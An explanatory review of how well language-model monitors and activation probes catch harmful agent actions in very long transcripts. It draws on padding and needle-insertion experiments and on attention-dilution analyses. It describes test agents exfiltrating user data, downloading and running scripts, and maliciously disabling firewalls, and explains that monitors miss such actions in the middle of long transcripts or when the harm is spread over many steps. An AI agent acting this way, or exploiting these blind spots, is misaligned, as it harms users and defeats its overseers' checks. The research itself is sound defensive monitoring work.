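# Reliability of monitors and activation probes on very long agent transcripts

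## What is monitored, and how a monitor is scored

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it open files, run commands or browse the web. It can work for hours without anyone approving each step. Companies that build or use agents want to notice when one does harm, such as sending a customer's data to an outside server or switching off a safeguard that blocks it. Agents do more than any staff could read, so automatic monitors do much of the checking. There are two main kinds. A *language-model monitor* is a second language model that reads the record of the agent's work and returns a verdict. An *activation probe* is a small classifier whose input is the numbers that the agent's own model computes while it runs, not the text.

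Researchers developed monitors and activation probes largely on short texts, but agent transcripts have grown to hundreds of thousands of tokens. A token is the unit of text a language model reads, often a word or part of one, and half a million tokens is about as much text as four novels. Whether an error rate measured on a two-page conversation holds for a transcript that long depends a good deal on what the transcript contains.

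### What fills a long transcript

One run of an agent on a task, from the first instruction to the last action, is an *episode*, and the full record of it is a *transcript*. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, write a transcript as a sequence:

(system prompt, user prompt, (r₁, a₁, o₁), (r₂, a₂, o₂), …)

Each turn consists of reasoning r, an action a (usually a tool call) and an observation o (the tool's output). Suppose a developer asks a coding agent why the payment tests fail. The agent reasons for a few lines and requests the test file, which the tool returns in full. It then searches the repository, opens the modules it finds, edits one of them, runs the tests and gets a log of two thousand lines. By this point the transcript contains dozens of pages of tool output and perhaps one page written by the agent.

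Measurements of ordinary coding work support this. In a preliminary experiment on a small benchmark sample, Lindenbauer and colleagues found that observations made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent. Mason (2026), in *The Missing Memory Hierarchy*, found a similar share in 857 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Tool results took up 79.4% of the conversation by bytes, the assistant's text 12.7% and the user's 7.9%. Three quarters of the tool output was file contents. All of Mason's sessions came from one heavy user, which makes the agreement weaker evidence than it looks, although the two figures do come from different agents.

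The proportion varies. *SHERLOC* (2026) reports that a reasoning model that only had to locate bugs produced an average of 19,500 tokens of reasoning, compared with 9,000 tokens of tool output. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports that thinking made up between 29% and 68% of what two reasoning models wrote as agents, depending on model and task. But Zhu, Jacob and colleagues note in *TraceLab* (2026) that the logs Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex leave on a developer's machine contain reasoning only in encrypted form. A monitor that has only such a log may therefore miss a large part of what the agent wrote.

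Where tool output dominates a transcript, most of what a monitor reads is source code, test logs and web pages that other people or programs produced, rather than the agent's own actions. The harmful act may be one line of a command.

### How long transcripts get

Zhu and colleagues collected 4,265 sessions of Claude Code and Codex from 43 developers between September 2025 and June 2026. They measure work in steps, where a step is one call to the model plus the tool calls it makes. Nearly all steps enlarged the context, and those that did added an average of 1,719 tokens in Claude Code and 1,838 in Codex. At that rate, an agent reaches 500,000 tokens in about 270 to 290 steps.

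Very long sessions are rare, but they matter for monitoring because they contain a large share of all actions, which are what a monitor is meant to catch. The median session had 15 steps that followed a tool result, one in ten had 135 or more, and one in a hundred had over 1,100. In the Claude Code data, almost a quarter of all model calls (33,257 of 140,338) came with more than 256,000 tokens of earlier context, and one in a hundred came with more than 918,000.

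Some agents produce long transcripts as a matter of course:

- *WebCoder* (2026), on training an agent to build websites, gives a median length of 364,000 tokens over 1,556 episodes, with one in ten above 903,000 and a maximum of 2.02 million. The median episode ran to 153 turns.
- *3DCodeFactory* (2026), whose agents write code for 3D scenes, gives an average of 1,094,500 tokens and 414 tool calls.
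- In *GameLogicBench* (2026), a test of coding agents on the logic of computer games, Claude Opus 5 took in about 280,000 tokens of new input per task and wrote 74,000, which puts the transcript at roughly 350,000 at most.

These token totals may not all count the same thing. Agent software resends the entire history to the model at every call, as Mason explains, so a total over all calls counts the same file many times. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, reports that the model processed 7.6 million tokens in the median trial, but most of that was replayed context, and the transcript itself is far shorter. *3DCodeFactory* also labels its average "cumulative", but the figure works out to about 2,650 tokens per tool call, which suggests that it counts each token once.

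A transcript can also outgrow the agent's *context window*, the largest number of tokens that a model accepts in one call. The *WebCoder* agent had a window of 116,736 tokens. As the window fills up, the software performs *compaction*: it replaces the earlier history with a summary, and the agent continues from there. This happened at least once in 9.7% of the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected. Because compaction makes the length hard to state exactly, *WebCoder* approximates it as the largest single prompt plus everything the agent wrote. Since no prompt could exceed the window, the agent must have written close to 250,000 tokens in the median episode. (The approximation leaves out tool results that compaction removed, so it can't be used to work out what share of the full record they made up.) Compaction matters for a monitor because the saved transcript may be quite different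 from the text in the agent's context at a given moment.

Researchers mostly test monitors on transcripts much shorter than those that need monitoring. Martin and Roger write in *Classifier Context Rot* that transcripts needing monitoring often exceed 500,000 tokens, while earlier benchmarks for agent monitoring rarely contain any above 100,000. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026), which trains probes on the activations of coding agents, uses transcripts with a median length of 36,000 tokens. Researchers often make long test cases by *padding*, which means adding harmless material around a short transcript. Others test on long prompts, or on conversations of a few dozen turns. These results are only indirect evidence about real long transcripts, because a padded transcript has a seam where unrelated work meets the part under test, and a long prompt contains no agent actions.

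### From transcript to verdict

A language-model monitor takes instructions and a transcript as input. The instructions describe the behaviour to look for and the form of the answer, which may be yes or no, or a suspicion score, for example from 0 to 100. The monitor writes its answer as text, sometimes after long reasoning, and a simple program extracts the verdict. Designs differ in what the monitor sees, whether it carries information over from one part of the transcript to the next, and whether it judges the content of a conversation or the agent's actions. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) treats these as the main design choices.

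Monitors also differ in timing. A monitor that runs during the episode can stop the agent, but it must decide from an incomplete transcript. One that runs afterward can read the full transcript, but it is too late to prevent anything. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) shows the usual arrangement, in which the monitor reads the transcript so far at every step, and a single alarm at any step flags the entire episode.

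Monitoring an agent by rereading its transcript at every step costs much more than reading the transcript once at the end. Zhu and colleagues list a price of $5 per million input tokens for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 to 4.8 models. At that price, one reading of a finished transcript of 500,000 tokens costs $2.50. A monitor that rereads the growing transcript at each of 290 steps processes about 73 million tokens, which costs about $36 per episode even with the provider's tenfold discount for cached text.

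An activation probe avoids nearly all of that cost. While the agent's model processes a text, it computes at each of its layers a long list of numbers for every token. That list, the *activation*, is the model's internal representation of the token in its context. Call it x. The simplest probe holds a list of weights w of the same length and a constant b, and computes

score = w·x + b

where w·x means: multiply each number in x by the corresponding weight and add up the results. With three numbers instead of several thousand, let x = (0.5, −1, 2), w = (1, 0.5, 0.8) and b = −1. The score is then 0.5 − 0.5 + 1.6 − 1 = 0.6. A standard function (the sigmoid) converts this into a value between 0 and 1, here about 0.65. The weights come from training: researchers run labelled harmful and harmless texts through the model, save the activations, and adjust w and b until the scores separate the two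 groups as well as they can. This gives one score per token, and a *pooling* rule, such as taking the average or the maximum, combines the scores into one for the whole text.

The agent's model already computes x to do its work, so the probe adds only a few thousand multiplications per token, while the model itself needs billions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with prompted language models at detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes did about as well as the stronger language models and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The comparison used prompts sent to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rather than agent transcripts, but probes save computation on transcripts for the same reason. However, a probe gives a number without an explanation, and only someone with access to the model's internals can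 run one, which rules out most customers of a commercial model.

### Counting misses and false alarms

Both kinds of monitor usually produce a score and have a *threshold*, the score above which the monitor raises an alarm. If a language model answers only yes or no, the wording of its instructions determines how readily it raises an alarm. In an invented example, a monitor gives each of 1,000 episodes a score between 0 and 1, and 10 of the episodes are harmful.

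| Threshold | Harmful episodes flagged (of 10) | Recall | Harmless episodes flagged (of 990) | False-positive rate | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 60% | 10 | 1.0% | 6 of 16 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 80% | 50 | 5.1% | 8 of 58 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 90% | 99 | 10.0% | 9 of 108 |

*Recall* is the share of harmful episodes that the monitor flags, and one minus recall is the miss rate. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless episodes that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a recall figure means little without the corresponding false-positive rate. The last column shows the effect of harm being rare. Even at a false-positive rate of 5%, 50 of the 58 alarms are false. With only 10 harmful episodes, each one changes recall by ten percentage points, which is a reason for caution with small test sets.

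*AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful episode scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. It measures ranking and doesn't depend on a threshold. If the harmful episode scores higher in 9,405 of the example's 10 × 990 = 9,900 pairs, AUROC is 0.95. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC is convenient for comparing monitors, but it can miss a problem that longer transcripts might cause. If every score rises by 0.2 because the transcripts are longer, the ranking and AUROC don't change, but harmless episodes that used to score below the threshold can now trigger alarms.

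Length can affect these figures in three ways. A language model may judge the same action less accurately when hundreds of thousands of other tokens surround it. A probe's weights may no longer fit the activations as context accumulates, since the model computes each activation from everything that came before. And a monitor that scores every step or token has more chances to raise an alarm in a longer episode, whether or not anything is wrong.

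A large context window does not resolve the first of these. Most of the transcripts described above would fit into the million-token windows that now exist, but a window's size is only the amount of text a model accepts. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) kept its tasks deliberately simple and varied the length of the input, and the performance of the models of that time still fell as the input grew. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) describes a similar decline in newer open models on long search tasks. A monitor's reliability on long transcripts also cannot be inferred from its results on short ones. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on constructed agent transcripts of 2 to 64 turns. Two of them were near-perfect on the short transcripts and barely better than chance on the long ones, and their short-transcript scores showed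 no sign of this weakness.

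## How often language-model monitors miss harmful actions in long transcripts

In a May 2026 preprint, Martin and Roger reported the most direct test of this question so far. They showed language-model monitors the same harmful actions in short and long coding transcripts and compared how often the monitors missed them. The monitors were Anthropic's Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, all frontier models at the time. All three missed more of the actions in the long transcripts, though the size of the increase varied a great deal.

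### The same action at two lengths

In the first of their two tests, which they call needle insertion, Martin and Roger started with a harmless transcript of one author's work with Claude Code. They picked one of the agent's calls to Bash, the command line the agent uses to run programs, and appended a harmful command. The command either sent some of the user's data to an address on Amazon's cloud service or downloaded a script from another address and ran it. In the earlier example of the failing payment tests, the altered line would run the tests as before and then upload customer data to a stranger's server. Martin and Roger consider these actions obvious enough that anyone who read the line would notice the harm.

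The second test uses transcripts from MonitorBench, a benchmark for agent monitors, in which a coding agent maliciously disables a firewall. This harm is subtler because agents also change firewall settings for good reasons, so the monitor can't judge by the command alone and has to work out whether the task called for it. Martin and Roger padded these transcripts with harmless Claude Code transcripts, in one version only before the harmful part and in another both before and after it.

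The monitor's instructions resemble those that Anthropic uses to check transcripts after the fact. They list kinds of harm, such as sabotage, deception and the weakening of security, and the monitor must judge whether the dialogue contains or enables any of them. The transcript comes next, followed by further guidance to be suspicious but balanced and not to flag certain legitimate activities. The monitor's answer must begin with "true" or "false".

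Two details of this format affect how to read the results. Part of the guidance comes after the transcript, so the monitor doesn't depend entirely on instructions from 800,000 tokens earlier. The verdict also comes first in the output, so a monitor without a separate reasoning phase has to give it before writing any analysis.

Martin and Roger adjusted the wording slightly for each model until it flagged fewer than 2% of harmless transcripts.

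### What a 2-fold or a 30-fold rise means

The three models missed the harmful action 2 to 30 times as often when 800,000 tokens of harmless activity preceded the MonitorBench transcripts as they did in the original transcripts. This is Martin and Roger's headline result, but it is hard to interpret without the miss rate on the original transcripts. The table shows what it implies for a few possible rates.

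| Miss rate on the original transcripts | After a 2-fold rise | After a 30-fold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 30% |
| 2% | 4% | 60% |
| 3% | 6% | 90% |
| 20% | 40% | impossible |

A miss rate can't exceed 100%, so the monitor with the largest increase, 30-fold, must have missed at most 3.3% of harmful episodes on the original transcripts. It isn't necessarily the worst monitor at 800,000 tokens. A monitor whose miss rate doubled from 20% to 40% would miss more than one whose rate rose from 1% to 30%. But the rise from 1% to 30% may be a worse surprise for someone who relies on the monitor, because a system that seemed to catch 99 harmful episodes in 100 would now catch 70.

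Large ratios can also change greatly with one or two more or fewer misses. Suppose a monitor reads 100 harmful transcripts and misses 1 in the original form and 30 in the padded form, a 30-fold rise. If it had happened to miss 2 in the original form, the rise would be 15-fold, and if it had missed none, the ratio would be undefined. Recall would fall by about 30 percentage points in each case. The 30-fold figure is therefore much less certain than the finding that all three models got worse.

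In the needle test, all three models were also much worse at detecting obvious commands in long transcripts than in short ones, and none caught every command at the longer length. This is in some ways the more troubling result, because it shows that long transcripts make harm harder to detect even when recognising it takes little judgement, as with a command that uploads a user's files to an unknown server.

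### Position and reasoning

Harmless text after a harmful action affects detection, as does text before it. With 500,000 tokens of padding before the MonitorBench transcript and 100,000 after it, a monitor with its reasoning switched off detected 5% of the harmful actions, which is hardly better than flagging episodes at random. The instructions allowed a false-positive rate of up to 2%. If that rate held at this length, then in 1,000 episodes, 10 of them harmful, the monitor would catch an average of 0.5 harmful episodes and wrongly flag up to 20 harmless ones. Opus 4.6 with extended thinking (Anthropic's name for a reasoning phase before the answer) also lost recall, but far less.

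Martin and Roger then moved the inserted command to different places in the transcript. The monitors did worst when it was in the middle, and again the effect was stronger without reasoning. When the transcript was cut off immediately after the command, the models could identify it. So the miss rate doesn't depend only on the transcript's total length, and a monitor's score on actions near the end is weak evidence of how well it catches actions halfway through.

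When a monitor reads a finished transcript, most of the agent's actions are far from the end. A Claude Code session grows by 100,000 tokens about every 58 steps on average. At that rate, four fifths of the actions in a 290-step episode are followed by at least 100,000 tokens.

More reasoning usually raised recall, but GPT-5.4 gained nothing from a larger reasoning budget when the padding came before the MonitorBench transcript. Opus 4.6 didn't use the larger budget, so raising the limit doesn't always make a monitor reason for longer. The evidence that some reasoning is better than none is stronger than the evidence that raising the limit further helps. Martin and Roger also tried reminders, repeated checks and fine-tuning, which recovered part of the loss in some tests.

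### Padding, false alarms and brief harm

This design uses the same harmful material at both lengths, so any drop in recall must come from the added text rather than from harder cases. Studies of naturally long transcripts lack this control.

The drawback of padding is that it joins unrelated pieces of work. In a real episode, the earlier work bears on the harmful action and could make the monitor's task easier or harder. For example, if the user wrote at step 20 that the agent must leave the firewall alone, the violation at step 250 is plain, provided that the monitor connects the two. But if the agent has spent two hundred steps on network settings, one more change looks routine. Padding includes neither kind of context, so it tests only the effect of irrelevant text, and only some of the text in a real session is irrelevant.

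The needle test has no such join, but the inserted command is unrelated to the surrounding work. That should make it easier to notice, which makes the misses more striking. The test covers only two types of command, inserted into one person's work, so the exact rates might differ with other commands or users.

Most sessions are also much shorter than 800,000 tokens, so the 2-fold to 30-fold range applies to the longest sessions in current use. Scaling the range down in proportion to length would be a mistake, because recall may not fall linearly.

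A more serious weakness is that Martin and Roger used yes-or-no answers and didn't measure the false-positive rate precisely. They warn that this makes comparisons between models less reliable than comparisons of one model across transcript lengths, because one model may answer "true" more readily than another.

Even for a single model with tuned instructions, the same wording may produce fewer alarms when the transcript is long. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of harmful transcripts and flags 1.5% of harmless ones at the original length, but catches 60% and flags 0.1% after padding. Its threshold for raising an alarm has risen, and instructions to flag more readily might recover some of the lost recall. If it catches 60% but still flags 1.5% of harmless transcripts after padding, it has become worse at telling the two kinds apart, and such instructions would raise recall only by adding false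 alarms. Recall alone can't distinguish these cases, because it is 60% in both.

A suspicion score would help separate them, because researchers could then compute AUROC at each length. It may also make a better monitor. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a score from 1 to 10 did significantly better than a yes-or-no verdict at low false-positive rates. The median transcript in one of its test sets is only about 4,500 tokens long, so it is unclear whether the advantage would hold at a hundred times that length. The paper also reports that repeated scores for one transcript varied little compared with the uncertainty from the choice of test transcripts. Collecting more transcripts would therefore improve the precision of Martin and Roger's numbers more than rerunning the monitor on the same ones.

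All the harmful actions in both tests also occupy a short stretch of the transcript, so the miss rates don't cover harm spread over many steps, each innocent on its own. Martin and Roger suggest that such harm could be even harder to detect, but they didn't test this.

### Episodes that were long to begin with

Tests that pad transcripts don't show whether monitors also do worse on episodes that are long because the task took a long time. Most of the evidence on this question comes from related tasks, in which a language model (often called a judge) decides whether an agent succeeded, which of two agents did better, or where an agent went wrong.

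The steepest decline is in AgentRewardBench, a public collection of web-agent episodes with expert labels and the verdicts of several automatic judges. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis that sorts the episodes into thirds by length and gives the sensitivity, or recall, of three judges.

| Judge | Sensitivity, shortest third | Sensitivity, longest third | Rise in miss rate |
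|---|---|---|---|
| AER | 84.0% | 18.2% | 16.0% to 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 36.4% | 11.6% to 63.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.6% | 47.7% | 12.4% to 52.3% |

The misses rose by a factor of 4 to 5.5, which is within the range that Martin and Roger found. But Ameur and colleagues define sensitivity as the share of successful episodes that the judge marks as successful, so a miss here is a success that the judge took for a failure. A monitor's job is closer to finding bad episodes, so marking a good episode as bad would count as a false alarm. The figures still show that a judge's error rate can differ greatly between short and long episodes of the same benchmark.

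Ameur and colleagues point out that these numbers don't show that length is the cause. They took the numbers from an earlier analysis without rerunning it, and they present them as motivation for their own work. The longest third includes episodes that reached a cap on length, and a judge has some reason to doubt that an agent cut off at the cap finished its task. Harder tasks probably take longer as well. The judges, which include GPT-4o from 2024, are also old by now.

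Ameur and colleagues are mainly interested in a practical consequence, and it carries over to monitors. Suppose that a company wants to know what share of its agents' episodes are harmful. It measures the monitor's recall s and false-positive rate f once, on a labelled sample, and then observes the share p of new episodes that the monitor flags. A standard correction gives

estimated share of harmful episodes = (p − f) / (s − f)

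In an invented case, the labelled sample consists of short transcripts, with s = 0.90 and f = 0.02. The company then applies the monitor to an agent with long transcripts, where recall is really 0.30 and the false-positive rate is unchanged. If 1% of this agent's episodes are harmful, the monitor flags

p = 0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0228

and the estimate is 0.0028 / 0.88, or about 0.3%. The company would conclude that 3 episodes in 1,000 are harmful when the true number is 10.

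More generally, write s′ and f′ for the rates on the new transcripts and θ for the true share of harmful episodes. The estimate is then off by

[θ(s′ − s) + (1 − θ)(f′ − f)] / (s − f)

When harm is rare, θ is close to zero and the second term dominates. In the invented case, a rise in the false-positive rate from 2% to 3% would outweigh the whole loss of recall and turn an underestimate into an overestimate. This is another reason a study of misses needs precise false-positive rates. The analysis that Ameur and colleagues cite corrected each agent's success rate on AgentRewardBench using error rates measured on the other agents. The corrected rates ranged from 18.6 percentage points too low to 9.7 points too high.

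Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, report a drop in accuracy at much shorter lengths. Their benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, contains 1,171 pairs of transcripts. Each pair shows two attempts at the same task with the same tools, and the evaluator has to choose the better one, so guessing gives 50%. Some evaluators are language-model judges, which read both transcripts in one input. Others are reward models, which are trained to rate quality, and many of these score each transcript separately. Accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens and fell sharply above 32,000, where several evaluators did worse than chance. The judges' accuracy fell most steeply.

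The below-chance result is weaker evidence of a complete breakdown than it appears. The longest transcript in the benchmark has 29,622 tokens, including the tool descriptions, so an input above 32,000 tokens must contain two transcripts. Few pairs can be that long, since the averages for the different task types range from about 1,200 to 6,600 tokens per transcript, and chance alone can push the result for a small group below 50%. Wang and colleagues presented every pair in both orders and averaged the outcomes, so a tendency to choose the first transcript can't explain the result.

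The same benchmark looks different when length means the number of turns:

| Turns | Accuracy of language-model judges | Accuracy of reward models that give a score |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

Here the language-model judges did better on the longest transcripts than on the shortest, and the reward models scored close to chance. This is nearly the opposite of the result when length is measured in tokens. The rows contain different mixes of tasks (tasks that need no tools are mostly very short), which may explain part of the pattern. Either way, the below-chance figure can't support a general claim that judges fail beyond 32,000 tokens.

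In the same work, Wang and colleagues examined individual errors and found that judges often failed to penalise a safety violation at the end of a transcript when a series of successful, harmless turns came before it. They call this "compliance inertia" but give no rate for it, and the benchmark has only 51 pairs on safety, with the longest transcript under 11,000 tokens. Still, the finding means that a harmless history can sway a judge long before the context window is close to full.

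*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) comes closer to the problem of locating one bad action. It tested seven models on finding the step that caused an agent to fail, using transcripts from two existing collections with annotated errors. The models' average accuracy fell as the transcripts grew longer. Part of that decline is expected, because a random guess is less likely to be right when there are more steps to choose from. Longer transcripts also contained more errors that weren't decisive. A sample of failed episodes had an average of 7.62 errors each, only one of which counted as the right answer. A monitor on a real session faces a similar difficulty, since a long transcript contains more suspicious-looking steps that are harmless or that the agent later corrects. The tests by Martin and Roger may be too easy in this respect, because padding with clean transcripts mostly leaves this difficulty out.

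### Differences between models, and newer monitors

*TRAJDEBUG* reports an average over seven models, which can hide large differences between them. In *The Oversight Gap*, the average over seven monitors declined smoothly with transcript length, but no single monitor did. Two older open models, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, lost up to 39 percentage points, while the other five stayed level or improved by up to 9. The average curve is therefore almost no help in choosing a monitor. The wide range that Martin and Roger found suggests that newer and larger models also differ from one another.

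Longer transcripts are sometimes easier to monitor. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) found that monitorability generally rose with transcript length in one agent setting with many turns. A longer transcript can give the monitor more evidence, unless the added text is only padding.

Nobody appears to have published a direct repeat of the padding tests on the successors to Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The recent results concern a broader task. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as monitors, including three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. One part of the benchmark uses real programming sessions in which the user eventually objected to a decision the agent had made. The monitor receives the session up to just before the objection and has to identify the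 decision that the user should have had a chance to check. In one example, an agent cleaning up after a session risks deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep.

The eight models scored between 0.26 and 0.51 out of 1 at identifying the decision when given the plain record, and a GPT-5.6 model scored highest. When Sun and colleagues first organised the record into a graph of actions and supporting evidence, seven of the eight scores rose, by at most about 0.10. Many of these decisions were reasonable choices that the user disagreed with, which are harder to identify than an upload of private files, so the scores aren't a miss rate for harmful actions. But the benchmark uses real sessions with no padding or inserted command, and even the newest monitors failed to identify a large share of the consequential decisions in them.

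## Why judging a long text is harder than finding a fact in it

The monitors that Martin and Roger tested missed obvious harmful commands in transcripts that fit inside the monitors' context windows, even though models do well on needle-in-a-haystack, the best-known test of long inputs. In that test, a researcher plants one sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated document and asks the model about it. Hong and colleagues note that models with context windows of a million tokens or more score near-perfectly. The *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026) cites scores above 98% for most current models as a reason to move to harder tests.

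A question about a fact gives the model more information about what to look for than a monitor's instructions do. In a typical needle-in-a-haystack test, the question is about the best writing advice the user got from a college classmate, and the sentence planted in the text repeats most of the question's words. The question also implies that an answer exists, so the model only has to produce the best match. A monitor's instructions describe kinds of harm, and the harmful line may share no words with them. Most transcripts contain nothing harmful, so the monitor also has to decide whether the best match is bad enough to count.

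### How attention spreads thin

A language model uses *attention* to bring information from earlier tokens to the one it is processing. In each layer, the model computes three lists of numbers for every token, called the query, the key and the value. Suppose a monitor has read a transcript and is about to write its verdict. Attention then takes three steps:

1. The model compares the query of the last token with the key of every token before it, which gives each of those tokens a score. A high score means a close match.
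2. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all of them. This operation, the *softmax*, produces weights that add up to 1.
3. It multiplies each token's value by its weight, adds up the results and passes the total on.

If one relevant token has score s and the other N − 1 tokens all score 0, the relevant token's weight is

e^s / (e^s + N − 1)

With s = 10, e^s is about 22,026. Among 1,000 tokens, the relevant token's weight is 22,026 / 23,025, or 0.96. Among 800,000 tokens, it is 22,026 / 822,025, or 0.027. The relevant token matches as well as before, but the irrelevant tokens' tiny weights now add up to 97% of the total, an effect called *attention dilution*.

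To keep a weight of 0.96 among 800,000 tokens, the relevant token would need a score of about 16.7. In general, its lead over the other tokens has to grow with the logarithm of the context length (*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, 2025). This growth is slow, and a model can learn to produce larger leads. The needle results suggest that current models do so when the question closely matches the target.

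The figure of 0.027 comes from a one-head calculation that is too simple to predict how any actual monitor would behave. A real model runs many of these operations, called heads, side by side in every layer, and one sharply focused head may be enough to pick out a harmful command. The command is also several tokens long, and the irrelevant tokens don't all score 0. Models put much of their weight on the first few tokens whatever these contain, a pattern called an *attention sink*. The tokens just after a command can pick up its content in an early layer and pass it to the last token in a later one. A monitor that reasons before its verdict can copy a suspicious line into its reasoning, so that the line is close by when it reaches the verdict. Some designs also don't use the softmax, and *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proposes a replacement that can give irrelevant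 tokens a weight of exactly zero.

### Dilution in trained models

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured dilution at close to a million tokens. The researchers trained a small model to identify the one relevant document in its context. On one set of web search queries, it was right 95.8% of the time with 500 documents and 0.2% with 10,000. In the layer where the model selects its answer, the share of the attention output that came from the right document fell from 0.91 to 0.01, while the output as a whole shrank by only about a third. They then trained a version that multiplies the attention scores by a factor proportional to log N, the correction that follows from the formula above. Accuracy with 10,000 documents rose to about 17%, which is good evidence that dilution caused part of the drop.

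Diluted attention probably didn't cause the whole drop. A comparison system that scores each document separately, and so has no shared attention to dilute, fell from 95.5% to 20.2% on the same queries as the collection grew. The collection contained many documents chosen because they resemble a right answer, and a larger collection has more of them. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, with no special training, fell from 95.0% to 16.2%, only slightly more than the comparison system. Look-alike documents could therefore explain most of Gemini's drop, which contrasts sharply with needle scores above 98%.

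All of that concerns retrieval, but *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) comes much closer to monitoring. It tested 15 safety classifiers, fairly small language models that label a prompt or a response as safe or unsafe, on short samples placed in Wikipedia text. As the total length grew from 256 to 32,768 words, average recall on harmful samples fell from 76% to 25%. In a control that filled the same length by repeating the harmful sample, recall fell only from 85% to 68%. The control is imperfect, because repetition also gives the classifier many more chances to notice the harm.

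Chen and colleagues then looked inside six of the classifiers. At the token where the classifier decides, the attention weight on the harmful sample fell by a factor of 3 to 5 as the text grew 128-fold. That is far less than an even spread of attention would produce, so the heads compensate for much of the added length. Two interventions tested whether the remaining loss matters:

- They hid the filler and left the harmful sample visible. Recall on the longer texts rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. (With the harmful sample hidden and some filler left visible, the classifiers still flagged 24% of the texts, so part of the measured recall isn't real detection.)
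- They left the text alone and multiplied the attention on the harmful sample by 8 in the 5% of heads that were most selective for it. Recall rose by 6.4 points. The same change in randomly chosen heads had no such effect.

The rise of 6.4 points shows that thin attention causes some misses. Most of the loss remains unexplained, although changing a few heads at a single token can't be expected to restore all of it.

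Recall also fell when the filler wasn't encyclopedia text. With source code, which is closer to what a coding agent reads, the six classifiers' average recall fell from 84% to 49%. With chat conversations, it fell from 69% to 27%.

### Position and training length

The best-known early result on long inputs is the 2023 finding, called "lost in the middle," that models used evidence less well when it was near the middle of the input than at either end. RULER, a 2024 benchmark, then showed that the input length models could actually use was far below what their developers advertised. Both results are now dated, and the first no longer holds for simple retrieval. Hong and colleagues tested 18 models with the fact to be retrieved at 11 different positions and found that position made no notable difference.

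Position still matters when classifiers judge harm. Chen and colleagues moved the same harmful samples to different places in a prompt. In 256-word prompts, recall was 6.7 points higher at the two ends than in the middle, and in 16,384-word prompts the gap was 30.9 points. Martin and Roger also found that monitors did worst on commands in the middle of a transcript. But two of the classifiers Chen and colleagues tested, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B and PolyGuard-7B, were fairly robust to position.

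One explanation is that models give more attention to tokens at the beginning and end of a text, regardless of what those tokens are. *FocuSFT* (2026) treats this bias and attention sinks as joint causes of dilution. It reports that 41.4% of a model's attention went to the content of the context after a modified fine-tuning procedure, compared with 13.5% after standard fine-tuning.

Another, simpler reason may be that most training examples are short. Gollapudi and colleagues trained their model on 256 documents at a time, and it still worked on inputs about ten times as long before its performance collapsed. A rival model trained on much longer inputs still found the right document for 16% of queries at the largest input size, but that model was also about seven times larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on longer inputs. There is less evidence for monitors. Developers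 train safety classifiers almost entirely on short texts, which may explain why recall fell even when the harmful sample filled the whole input. Martin and Roger recovered some recall by fine-tuning a monitor, but they didn't compare training on short transcripts with training on long ones.

### Failures after successful retrieval

A model can find the evidence in a long text and still fail to reason correctly from it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems and inserted essays between the facts at the start and the question at the end. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question word for word. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 exam problems perfectly, yet its accuracy in solving them fell by 24.2%. If monitors behave the same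 way, one could quote the harmful line on request and still return the wrong verdict.

Du and colleagues then removed the distraction by replacing the essays with blank space. Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list of 50 fell by 48 points. When they hid the filler from the model's attention, so that only the distance between facts and question grew, accuracy fell from 97% to 47%. They concluded that length alone does harm. But GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, larger commercial models of the time, made no mistakes on the blank-space version of this task.

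Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes the conclusion, because blank space and hidden tokens are themselves strange inputs. On exam questions, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B had these scores:

| Filler between facts and question (4,096 tokens) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text, visible | 57.5% |
| Neutral text, hidden from attention | 53.9% |
| Blank space | 36.0% |

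In a 32,000-token retrieval task, the same model answered correctly at least 96% of the time when neutral filler was visible and about half the time when that filler was hidden. Hiding the filler leaves a long gap in the position numbers the model receives, and its training included no such gaps.

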